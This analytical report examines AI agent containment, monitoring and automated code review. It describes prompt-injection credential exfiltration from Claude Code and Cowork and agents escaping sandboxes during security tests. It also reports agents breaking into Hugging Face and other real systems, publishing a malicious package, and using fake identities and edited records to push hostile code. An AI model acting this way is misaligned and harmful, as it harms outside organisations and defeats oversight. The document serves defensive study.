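Anthropic's usage data suggest that developers review fewer actions one by one as they gain experience. Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to let it run and step in when it goes off track. Anthropic expects this kind of supervision to get harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

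### When the user delivers the attack

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The email looked like ordinary collaboration and the prompt like routine instructions, but one setup step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The employee ran it. Over 25 runs of the same prompt, Claude sent the credentials out 24 times.

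This incident is the strongest case for containment in Anthropic's account, because the other safeguards were unlikely to stop it. Anthropic's training and classifiers rely heavily on what the user wants, and here the user gave the instruction. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. The person approving the agent's actions would have been the one who had just been fooled, and output review would have come too late.

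Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment would have stopped the attack, either by blocking the connection or by keeping the credentials out of reach. It reports no runs with those limits in place, but the reasoning is sound, because an operating system can block a connection however persuasive the prompt is. The 96% success rate is less informative because it describes one prompt, not attacks of this kind in general.

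The outcome would have depended on which sandbox the employee had. Claude Code's current default sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to block, so a command could have read them, and only the network rule could then have stopped it from sending them out. When a sandboxed command contacts an unapproved domain, Claude Code in manual mode asks the user, who in this case had already agreed to run the prompt. In auto mode, it refers the decision to the classifier, which takes into account what the user requested. With permission checks switched off, it allows the connection.

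Stricter settings would close these gaps. An administrator can prevent anyone from extending the list of domains during a session, and can block the credential files both in the sandbox and in the permission rules for Claude's own file tools. The exercise therefore strongly supports using a strict sandbox, but gives less support for the default settings.

The researchers later shared the prompt in the company's internal chat, where someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read it. They added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

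### Data that left through an approved destination

Two days after Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor showed how to get files out of it. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrates an attack in which hidden instructions in a file lead Claude to send the user's other files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, which Cowork has to contact to work. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, called the attack a creative workaround.

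The network filter worked as Anthropic had designed it to, letting the traffic through because its destination was on the approved list. In Anthropic's words, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." PromptArmor described the underlying flaw as already known and unresolved.

Anthropic now treats each entry on its list of approved domains as permission for Claude to use every function available there. It had previously thought of the list as a set of places Claude could safely connect to. Whoever approves a site that hosts software libraries is probably thinking only of downloads, but if the site also lets people upload files or publish messages, the agent can do those things too.

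To fix the problem in Cowork, Anthropic added a proxy that inspects requests to its service and passes only those carrying the session's own credential. The rule now restricts which account can receive the data, as well as which site. Anthropic could do this because it runs the service and issues the credential. For other services, somebody has to write a rule that separates permitted uses from the rest, as Cloudflare does with its Gatekeepers.

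By default, Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks requests based on the site's name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic tells users with stricter needs to install their own proxy that does. Cowork's network rules don't apply to web search, web fetching or connected services, so data could still leave through those routes even if a company carefully chose which domains to allow.

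### Components that failed and components that held

Anthropic says the established components in its products have been dependable. These include gVisor, which isolates the containers in claude.ai, and the hypervisor, the software that runs Cowork's virtual machine. By contrast, Anthropic built the proxy that let the files out itself.

People reported three flaws in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. When a developer opened a downloaded project, Claude Code processed some of the project's contents before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. An attacker's code could therefore run before the developer had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the developer's answer before processing those contents.

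Its advice is to rely on widely used components, because attackers and security researchers have tested them for far longer. This is sensible, but a component such as a hypervisor enforces the same general rule for every customer. A company still has to write code for decisions specific to its product, such as when to trust a folder or which requests to an approved service are legitimate. Anthropic's failures were in decisions of this kind, which no off-the-shelf component could have made.

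A sandbox with a good record can still be escaped. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task. The company's claims have also become more cautious. In 2025, it wrote that sandboxing ensures that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated", but its current documentation for Claude Code describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary".

### What security teams can't see

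Many companies install software on employees' computers to watch for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why this software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that contains the agent appears to the software as a single process, and the software can't inspect the files or commands inside it. Moving sessions to Anthropic's servers doesn't help, because the customer's monitoring software isn't installed there.

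Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Pluto Security, which examined Cowork, calls gaps in the product's audit records the most consequential limitation for businesses. According to Harmonic Security, by September 2026 Anthropic had extended its system for exporting compliance records to Cowork, but its audit log still didn't cover the product.

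This weakens the case for replacing oversight with containment. The finished work may show no trace of a theft, so only a record of the agent's activity could reveal an attack like PromptArmor's. Anthropic warns that even a log may show only a successful, authorized request. A company with both a sandbox and good logs still needs a person or software to work out which authorized requests were wrong.

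### How many people use a sandbox

A sandbox protects only the sessions that run in it. Zed's sandbox is on by default, but users or their companies have to turn on the one in Anthropic's Claude Code.

Nobody seems to have published an independent count of how many Claude Code users do so. Cursor reported that about a third of all requests to its product ran in a sandbox in early 2026. If a third of the 1,000 tasks in the expected-loss model ran in a sandbox, and those tasks were no riskier than the rest, the loss from the five harmful runs would fall from 500 units to about 342, compared with 25 if every task were sandboxed. Adding the 500 units from flawed output would bring the total to about 842, slightly worse than the 800 for review alone.

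The closest independent measurement covers OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves. *AgentWorm* (2026) examined 104 publicly indexed configurations and found that none had the sandbox enabled. Some owners had taken other security measures, as 29 of the 36 configurations that came from backup files had authentication set up for connections to the agent. People who leave such files in public may be less careful than average. Even if they are typical, the sample is small enough that the true share with the sandbox enabled could be as high as 3.5%.

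The evidence on how broadly users set permissions is better. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. Of these, 14.5% let Claude run any Python program without asking, 22.2% let it delete files without asking, and only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding an action. Developers don't normally publish these files, so this sample may also overrepresent careless developers.

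UpGuard measured permission rules, not sandbox settings, but the rules can undermine a sandbox. In manual mode, if a command fails inside the sandbox, a rule that lets it run without a prompt also lets Claude rerun it outside without a prompt. A developer who once clicked "don't ask again" for Python and later turned on the sandbox may not realize that Python programs can still run outside it. Disabling these reruns removes the problem.

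Add-on programs such as MCP servers are another way around the boundary, and Claude Code runs local ones outside its sandbox. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,660 agent setups on GitHub. Among those that configured MCP servers, 24.5% didn't specify a fixed version for at least one, so the program could change after a developer had checked it. The study did not measure whether any harm resulted.

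Longer lists of forbidden commands probably wouldn't help much. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which 69.0% to 98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. For users, sandboxes are a clear improvement on command lists because a sandbox limits what any command can do, whereas lists of forbidden commands are meant to recognize bad commands from their text. Cursor built a sandbox instead of offering ever more detailed lists of allowed commands, according to its *Agent Sandboxing*.

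### The folder where the work is made

Better engineering could fix most of these failures, but it can't keep the agent out of the workspace, because the agent has to work there to produce what the user asked for. Anthropic says that a compromised Claude could still damage anything in Cowork's workspace folder, and that Cowork is designed to make that folder the only thing Claude can reach.

Finer controls help prevent some kinds of damage. Cowork can attach a folder as read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option would stop Cowork from deleting invoices in a folder, but not from entering wrong totals in them.

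Code poses a further problem because files in the workspace may later run outside the sandbox. In an experiment from *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), a sandbox around an agent's commands stopped 18 of 74 attacks, but none of the eight that left files for the developer to run later.

Anthropic in effect asks Cowork users to give up most action approval but keep reviewing output. It tells them that they shouldn't expect to check every command, and should instead watch for signs that Claude is going beyond the task. It also tells them to keep backups, check the results of scheduled tasks after each run, and remember that they remain responsible for what Claude does on their behalf.

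That division suits office workers particularly well, because an accountant who doesn't know what a shell command will do may be good at spotting errors in a budget.

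## Incidents where the boundary failed, and where the delivered work did the harm

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, each disclosed that agents had acted against outside organizations during security tests. The tests measured how well models can attack computer systems, so the agents were told to break into something. The testers had also switched off safeguards that normally apply to customers' agents. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that ChatGPT's ordinary settings could reduce its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold.

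The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would do such things. They are better evidence of how long a failed boundary can go unnoticed and what leads someone to notice it.

### Three test environments

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended boundary | No direct internet access, with software packages supplied by an internal service | No internet access | No access to AISI's other systems, but open internet access |
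| Part played by misconfiguration | Little, since the agents exploited software flaws that nobody knew about | Decisive, since the test machines had a live connection | None in the boundary, some in the task prompts |
| Time unnoticed | About nine days from the first break-in until OpenAI made the connection | About three months for the earliest case | Three days at most |
| Who found it, and how | Hugging Face, in its own systems, then OpenAI, after an alert about its own | Anthropic, by reviewing transcripts of old tests | AISI's security team, after an alert about unusual outgoing data |

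OpenAI's technical report on its incident describes agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI partly blames the test. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198.

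OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the security test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

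On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. They took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not yet know about the message board.

According to Washington Examiner's *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into machine learning company Hugging Face*, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked its models to the breach only on 20 July, when staff investigating a separate alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored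 elsewhere.

That disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents across six runs, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but it did. Fortune (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. Anthropic calls it a misunderstanding between the two companies and says either could have caught it.

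In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude took credentials from the company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it recognized that the system was real but carried on. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a UK study in which the institute ran one challenge 122 times across seven models and found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet for others, and later agents found and used them.

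The agents misused internet access that AISI had given them on purpose. They didn't escape from anything, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes. According to AISI's technical report, as cited by the legal news service Out-Law, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going out of bounds. AISI doesn't regard that as a full explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions.

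### Does someone have to read the records?

Somebody discovered each of these incidents by examining a record, such as a transcript, a network alert or a set of stored files. This is limited evidence that containment only works if someone reads the records, because nobody could have disclosed an incident that left no record or whose records nobody examined.

The delays in discovering incidents are better evidence. Anthropic had kept its transcripts but hadn't checked them for this problem, and the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. AISI had general security monitoring, which raised an alert within three days of the first unauthorized action. By September, OpenAI had a system that monitored its agents while they ran. On 20 September, an agent in training found a hole in the network filter and began consulting a chatbot on the internet. The system raised an alert roughly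 12 minutes after the first question got through (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). These are only a few incidents of different kinds, but those under closer monitoring were discovered faster.

Quick detection and repair matter a great deal because a broken boundary exposes every run until somebody fixes it. In the expected-loss model, the sandbox saves 475 units per 1,000 tasks by limiting the harm from five bad runs. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks a week and its sandbox silently stops working. The company loses an extra 6,175 units if nobody notices for 13 weeks, but only about 68 if a monitor reveals the problem within a day.

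Anthropic's incidents support the objection that a company should test its boundary instead of reading records. Somebody could have tried to load a web page from the test machine before the first run, which would have taken far less effort than going through 141,006 transcripts three months later. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

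Such a test would not have helped AISI, because its boundary was set up as the institute intended. The agents did harm through a connection they were allowed to use, much as the files left Cowork through an approved destination. Only a record of what the agents did with the connection could show that something was wrong. Testing would have prevented OpenAI's breach only if the testers had found the unknown software flaws before the agents did.

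So a weaker version of the claim is true. Testing can find some holes before an agent does, but a company also needs records for the holes its testers miss and for harm that agents do with permitted access.

#### Who reads them

People can't read records on this scale unaided. AISI combined automated scanning of its transcripts with expert analysis, and OpenAI now uses models to read the reasoning its agents write as they work.

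Some of the records were easy to interpret once someone looked. Early in one of Anthropic's runs, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An automated monitor instructed to look for such statements would have had good reason to alert someone.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It also says auto-review, the automatic approver in Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session it tested. OpenAI separately replayed a small set of sessions in which one of its models had misbehaved during internal use. New safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be minor.

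These results are encouraging, but they all come from incidents that OpenAI already knew about when it ran the tests. They don't show how well the monitors would detect a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

Reading the records isn't enough either. On 27 June, the monitoring tool worked and the responders correctly identified where the activity came from, but the test went on. They had no rule for what to do next. OpenAI has since added a rule that its teams should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

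### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI also had trouble stopping the agent in the September incident. A staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes after it fired. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff had to shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

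On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would no longer give its most advanced (frontier) models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, these models escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet, and the company strengthened its defences before it resumed training. That result supports regular testing of this kind, because the environment had presumably looked secure to the people who built it.

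OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brings these measures together. According to 日本時事新聞's news report on the document, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), research models now run behind three layers of isolation, attacks on the containment continue, and OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models produce. If a model reaches the internet, the system pages security staff and stops the job automatically.

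A central system can also halt any research job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system goes down.

The 35 seconds start when a person decides to stop the job or an automatic rule triggers the stop. In September, if someone had decided to stop the run when the staff member acknowledged the alert, it would have ended about 16 minutes after the agent's first successful question, instead of about two hours and 40 minutes after it. But a faster switch would have made no difference on 27 June, when staff chose not to use one, or in Anthropic's incidents, when nobody knew there was anything to stop.

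OpenAI relies much less on containment once its employees start using a model for real work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. The company calls this a major change in risk and depends more on classifiers, monitoring and the model's own training.

Product sandboxes have the same difficulty with the workspace folder. OpenAI can seal off a training run because nobody outside needs what the agent makes there.

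### The XZ Utils backdoor

Each incident above began when an agent did something harmful during a run. Harm can also come later, from work that people have accepted. The clearest example is from 2024, though as far as anyone knows a person wrote the code.

Almost every version of Linux includes XZ Utils, a set of compression tools. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes to it. Other accounts, which may well have belonged to the same person or group, pressed the project's overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan eventually became a maintainer and could publish official releases.

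In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers. Jia Tan hid most of the hostile code in files that looked like test data, in a form that people can't read. The script that activated it was in the release package that Linux distributors download but not in the public source repository, so someone who carefully read every change in the repository would not have seen it.

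Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while testing something else. He noticed that logins were using a surprising amount of processor time and taking about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then, the backdoored releases had reached the test versions of several Linux distributions, but hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run.

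A sandbox around Jia Tan's computer would have changed nothing, because Jia Tan needed only to write files in the project and publish releases, which is what a maintainer does. Ordinary output review would probably have failed too, because the important parts were unreadable or missing from the repository and Jia Tan was one of the reviewers.

Two other measures could have helped. If the project had built its releases automatically from the public source, the script would have had to appear where others could read it. Containing the finished software would also have reduced the danger. The login program didn't need XZ Utils, but some distributions had modified it in a way that also loaded the compression code. Without that modification, the backdoor couldn't have reached the login program in this way.

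### Agents that tried to get hostile code accepted

In AISI's most serious case, an agent did something similar within days. It wrote malicious code for a real open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

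The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance, not on a technical barrier.

Blocking internet access would have prevented this, and AISI now has to justify giving an agent that access instead of allowing it by default. But a company that uses an agent to contribute to open-source projects has to let it submit pull requests. A sandbox could restrict the agent to one account and one project, but the maintainer would still decide whether to accept the code.

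This is the best example in these reports of output review doing something that containing the author couldn't have done without also blocking legitimate work, but it is only one success. In experiments, reviewers missed between about a third and nearly all of the honest mistakes planted in code, depending on the mistake. The agent's public behaviour may also have given this maintainer more reason for suspicion than the code did.

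One of Anthropic's incidents shows what can happen when nobody reads the code. While trying to attack a fictional company, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It mistook the registry for part of the exercise. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic security system removed it.

One of the 15 belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install.

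A working boundary around Claude would have stopped this by preventing it from publishing anything, but the security company didn't control that boundary. The company could have protected itself by running unknown packages in a sandbox with no credentials. Reading each package first would be impractical for a scanner that processes large numbers of them. So containment can also replace review for a recipient that only wants to examine the code, but not for one that wants to use it in its own product, because the code then needs real access.

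### Honest mistakes in AI-written software

An AI agent can deliver harmful code without a hostile plan. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he hadn't written any of its code himself. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that outsiders could read and change the site's production database, which held private messages, about 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses. Moltbook's team fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz.

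A sandbox around the AI that wrote the site would have made no difference. Like the refund function, the site worked, but it lacked a proper rule about who could see what. Recognizing this flaw took less knowledge of what the owner wanted than the refund case did, since no owner would want to publish users' tokens. A security scanner or a reviewer told to look for security problems would have had a good chance of finding it.

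In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a live system, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2026. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a tool that customers use to track their spending was disrupted for 13 hours. Amazon blamed human error, saying that the engineer involved had broader access than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

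The harm came from an action the agent took during the run, not from code it wrote. An agent without permission to delete the environment couldn't have caused it, and output review would have come too late. Peer review before granting access is closer to action approval. It seems a sensible form of approval because a colleague considers one important decision instead of hundreds of small ones.

In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that an internal Amazon briefing listed AI-assisted changes among the factors behind a series of outages. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. Outsiders can't settle whether AI-written code was to blame without records of who or what wrote each change and who read it.

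### Failures that produce no report

These cases don't provide a failure rate that a company could use to estimate its own risk. Anthropic found unauthorized access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorized actions in one run in 12. The second rate is almost 2,000 times the first, but AISI gave every agent an open connection, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of its runs had one.

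Most of the reports also come from AI developers and a government institute, which have particular reasons to investigate and publish. An ordinary company that ships a flaw written by an agent may fix it without recording that an agent wrote it, let alone telling anyone outside the company.

Unnoticed failures are the hardest to estimate. The two organizations that Anthropic reached learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic had kept transcripts of its tests. Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor because it slowed logins, and a better-made one might not have slowed them. A shop with the faulty refund function would issue slightly too much store credit each month and could easily mistake the loss for ordinary fraud.

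## Companies that ship changes no person has read

By 2026, Meta had merged more than 331,000 code changes approved by an automatic system instead of a colleague. Some came from RACER, an agent that does routine maintenance such as removing dead code. RACER already works in a sandbox, but Meta evidently couldn't rely on the sandbox to decide which changes need a human reviewer, because it built a separate system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), to do that.

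*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's reviewers were falling behind. In one year, the amount of code in each change roughly doubled and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, so the amount of code per developer rose to about three times what it had been. Agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes. Meanwhile, reviewers got to a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours.

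### How RADAR decides

Meta calls a proposed change a diff, and a diff "lands" when it becomes part of the codebase. RADAR puts each diff through a series of checks, and a diff that fails any of them goes to a human reviewer.

RADAR first checks where a diff came from, because Meta trusts some sources more than others. The last column shows how low a diff's risk score must rank before the diff can skip human review.

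| Source | What Meta requires of the source | Usual risk cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed script that makes the same mechanical edit everywhere | People have approved the script | None |
| A script that uses AI to write each edit | People have approved the setup | Safest 20% |
| RACER, working from a standing prompt | No production incidents in 60 days, few reverts or rejections, and a daily limit | Safest 50% for trusted prompts, 20% for others |
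| A person | A suitable role and on-call duties | Safest 5% |

Fixed rules then exclude categories of code, such as open-source projects and code covered by financial reporting law. Meta also bars RACER prompts with "test" in their names, so that an agent doesn't change the company's test infrastructure without a person watching.

The risk score is a machine learning model's prediction of how likely a diff is to cause a production incident. Organizations within Meta can choose their own cut-offs. One organization has effectively switched the score off for diffs from automated sources and relies on the next check instead.

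That check is an AI reviewer. It reads the code and sorts each part of the diff into a safe category, such as formatting, comments or dead code removal, or a risky one, such as logic errors or security flaws. It approves a diff automatically only if every part is safe and its confidence is at least eight out of ten. The usual automated builds and tests must also give acceptable results.

A diff from an automated source then lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author whose diff passes can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the diff also passes a stricter set of checks, nobody has to review it.

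The faulty refund function would probably not ship without a person reading it. It adds business logic that moves money, and the AI reviewer is supposed to refer business logic to a person when it needs human judgement. RADAR mostly skips human review for changes that are unlikely to contain such a flaw.

### What RADAR's low incident rate shows

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. They report that RADAR's diffs had a third of the revert rate of other diffs and a fiftieth of the incident rate.

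It would be easy to conclude that automated review is as good as human review, or even better. But RADAR selects diffs that were unlikely to cause incidents in the first place. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of diffs then cause the remaining 40% of incidents, which gives these rates relative to the average:

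- unflagged diffs: 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44
- flagged diffs: 0.60 / 0.10 = 6

Flagged diffs cause incidents 13.5 times as often as unflagged ones, even when Meta reviews both groups the same way. A company could therefore ship every unflagged diff without anyone reading it, give the flagged ones ordinary human review, and still report a far lower incident rate for the unread code.

The reported gap is 50-fold, not 13.5-fold, but RADAR's other filters could account for the rest. Its cut-offs are stricter than the one in the example, it drops any RACER prompt with a recent incident, and comments and formatting rarely break anything. But the diffs outside RADAR also include many harmless ones, which would narrow the gap. No one can work out from the published figures how much the AI reviewer contributed.

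The denominator is also odd, because Adams and colleagues calculate both rates from all the diffs RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 it didn't land. If none of those ever landed, and the rates for other diffs count only landed ones, RADAR's incident rate per landed diff would be about 1/31 of the rate for other diffs, and its revert rate would be about half the rate for other diffs instead of a third.

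The result does support a more modest conclusion, that Meta may well be right to stop reading RADAR's diffs because there is so little for a reviewer to catch. If other diffs caused 50 incidents per 100,000 (an invented figure), RADAR's would cause one, and even perfect human reviewers would have to read 100,000 diffs to prevent it. According to a footnote in the paper, experts examined the incidents by hand and apparently judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them.

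This conclusion covers only harm that somebody declares an incident. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that some reverts are only precautions. They also warn that their results may not hold at companies with less reliable tests or less gradual releases.

The paper's evidence on loosening the rules is weaker. Meta relaxed the risk cut-off from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, and the paper concludes that safety didn't suffer. But it gives incident and revert rates only for all 535,000 diffs together, so readers can't compare the periods before and after the change. The paper also says RADAR cut the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because no time can fall by more than 100%. Presumably, human-reviewed diffs took three or four times as long.

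Meta could measure how much human review adds by also sending a random sample of eligible diffs to human reviewers and recording the flaws they find. RADAR reviews up to 25,000 diffs a day, so even 1% would provide a large sample within weeks.

#### Reading only the risky changes

The same risk score is a strong reason to read selectively. In the expected-loss model, reviewers save 200 units by reading all 1,000 outputs and 60 by reading 300 at random. With a score as good as the one in Meta's example, they could save 120 by reading only the 100 riskiest outputs, because those include three of the five flawed ones.

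Reading one of the 100 risky outputs is worth 1.2 units, while reading one of the other 900 is worth about 0.09. If a reading costs between those amounts, the company should read the risky outputs and skip the rest.

However, a score trained on past incidents can flag only the kinds of change that have led to incidents before. If the shop never declared an incident over wrongly paid store credit, its score would have no basis for ranking refund code as risky.

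### How the Claude Code team reviews code

RADAR handles only low-risk changes, whereas AI reviewers read every pull request on Anthropic's Claude Code team. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes the team's review process.

Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reads the changes in a fresh context. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on whether each reported bug is real, and there is a separate security review. Unresolved findings and failed tests block the merge.

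A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. After the merge, the change goes first to Anthropic's own staff and then gradually to everyone else, with switches to turn features off quickly.

The team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It treats a rise in reverts or incidents as a sign that it has cut human review too far. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%.

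These figures are encouraging, but the number of reverts may still have grown. If pull requests exactly doubled and the revert share fell by exactly 40%, the team reverted 20% more changes than before. Claude may also have improved over those months, which would have lowered the revert share no matter who reviewed the code. And a change is reverted only if somebody notices a problem, so a flaw like the one in the refund function, which produces no errors, might not show up in either of the team's measures.

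The process has had some strange failures. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and an AI reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. The team has since limited reviews to three rounds, after which the author has to rethink the change. The team also says it doesn't yet have one control, which InfoQ's summary doesn't identify.

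Other companies use similar tiers. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore* describes a rule that requires one approval, from a person or an AI, for low-risk changes, and approval from a person other than the author for high-risk changes. Changes to the files that define high-risk are themselves high-risk, so an agent can't loosen the rule without a person's approval. Any company with tiers should protect its definitions this way, which is similar to keeping acceptance tests out of an agent's reach.

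Anthropic's advice to customers has been more cautious than its own team's practice. When Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, it left approval to people. Its guide to AI in pull request review tells customers to require approval from a code owner, someone responsible for that part of the code. But in November 2026, the company unveiled a test version of Claude Ship, which can fix and approve changes by itself. Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, reports Anthropic's warning that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

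### When the author and the reviewers are the same model

In the Claude Code team's account, Claude wrote most of the code, and every AI reviewer is also Claude. A developer who blogs as paddo considers this the main weakness of an otherwise good process (*Claude Reviewing Claude*, 2026).

Suppose each of five AI reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a certain bug. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If they have exactly the same blind spots, all five will miss it 30% of the time, and four of the reviews add nothing. Copies of one model are probably somewhere in between.

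paddo's own tests suggest that the overlap is considerable. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, no company's model succeeded.

paddo also searched five weeks of logs for cases in which another company's model had reviewed a change after Claude. In 29 of 51 such reviews, the other model found at least one serious bug. One was a refund that the software counted twice after a payment service timed out, and another let one user read a different user's files. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

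These numbers are rough, as paddo says. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, some code changed between the two reviews, and Claude judged which findings were real. Without a second Claude review for comparison, it is unclear how many of the bugs took a different model to find and how many Claude would have found on another look. Still, one more review costs little compared with a double refund.

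#### AI reviewers at Anthropic and on GitHub

*The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of the findings of the company's AI reviewer as incorrect. Engineers may not mark every bad finding, however. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the reviewer.

Osmani also cites an Anthropic analysis, which found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had missed these bugs, so automated review would have been a valuable addition to human review. The analysis doesn't show what would happen without human review, because it leaves out every bug that people caught.

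Results on GitHub look much worse. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) uses the AIDev data to compare agents' pull requests that received comments but no formal approval or rejection. Developers merged 45.2% of the 281 with only AI reviewers and 68.4% of the 1,176 with only human reviewers.

One paper concludes from merge rates that AI reviewers should assist people, not replace them. That may be good advice, but merge rates are poor evidence for it. If nobody in a project wants a change, the pull request may get no human reviewer and go unmerged, however good the AI's review was. A good reviewer also stops bad changes, which lowers the merge rate.

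Chowdhury and colleagues looked further at the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that developers closed without merging. In 60% of them, fewer than a third of the comments mentioned a serious problem, judged mainly by keywords. They take this as a sign that useless comments contributed to the closures. But they didn't do the same count for merged pull requests, where the comments may have been just as useless.

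### Proofs that a machine checks

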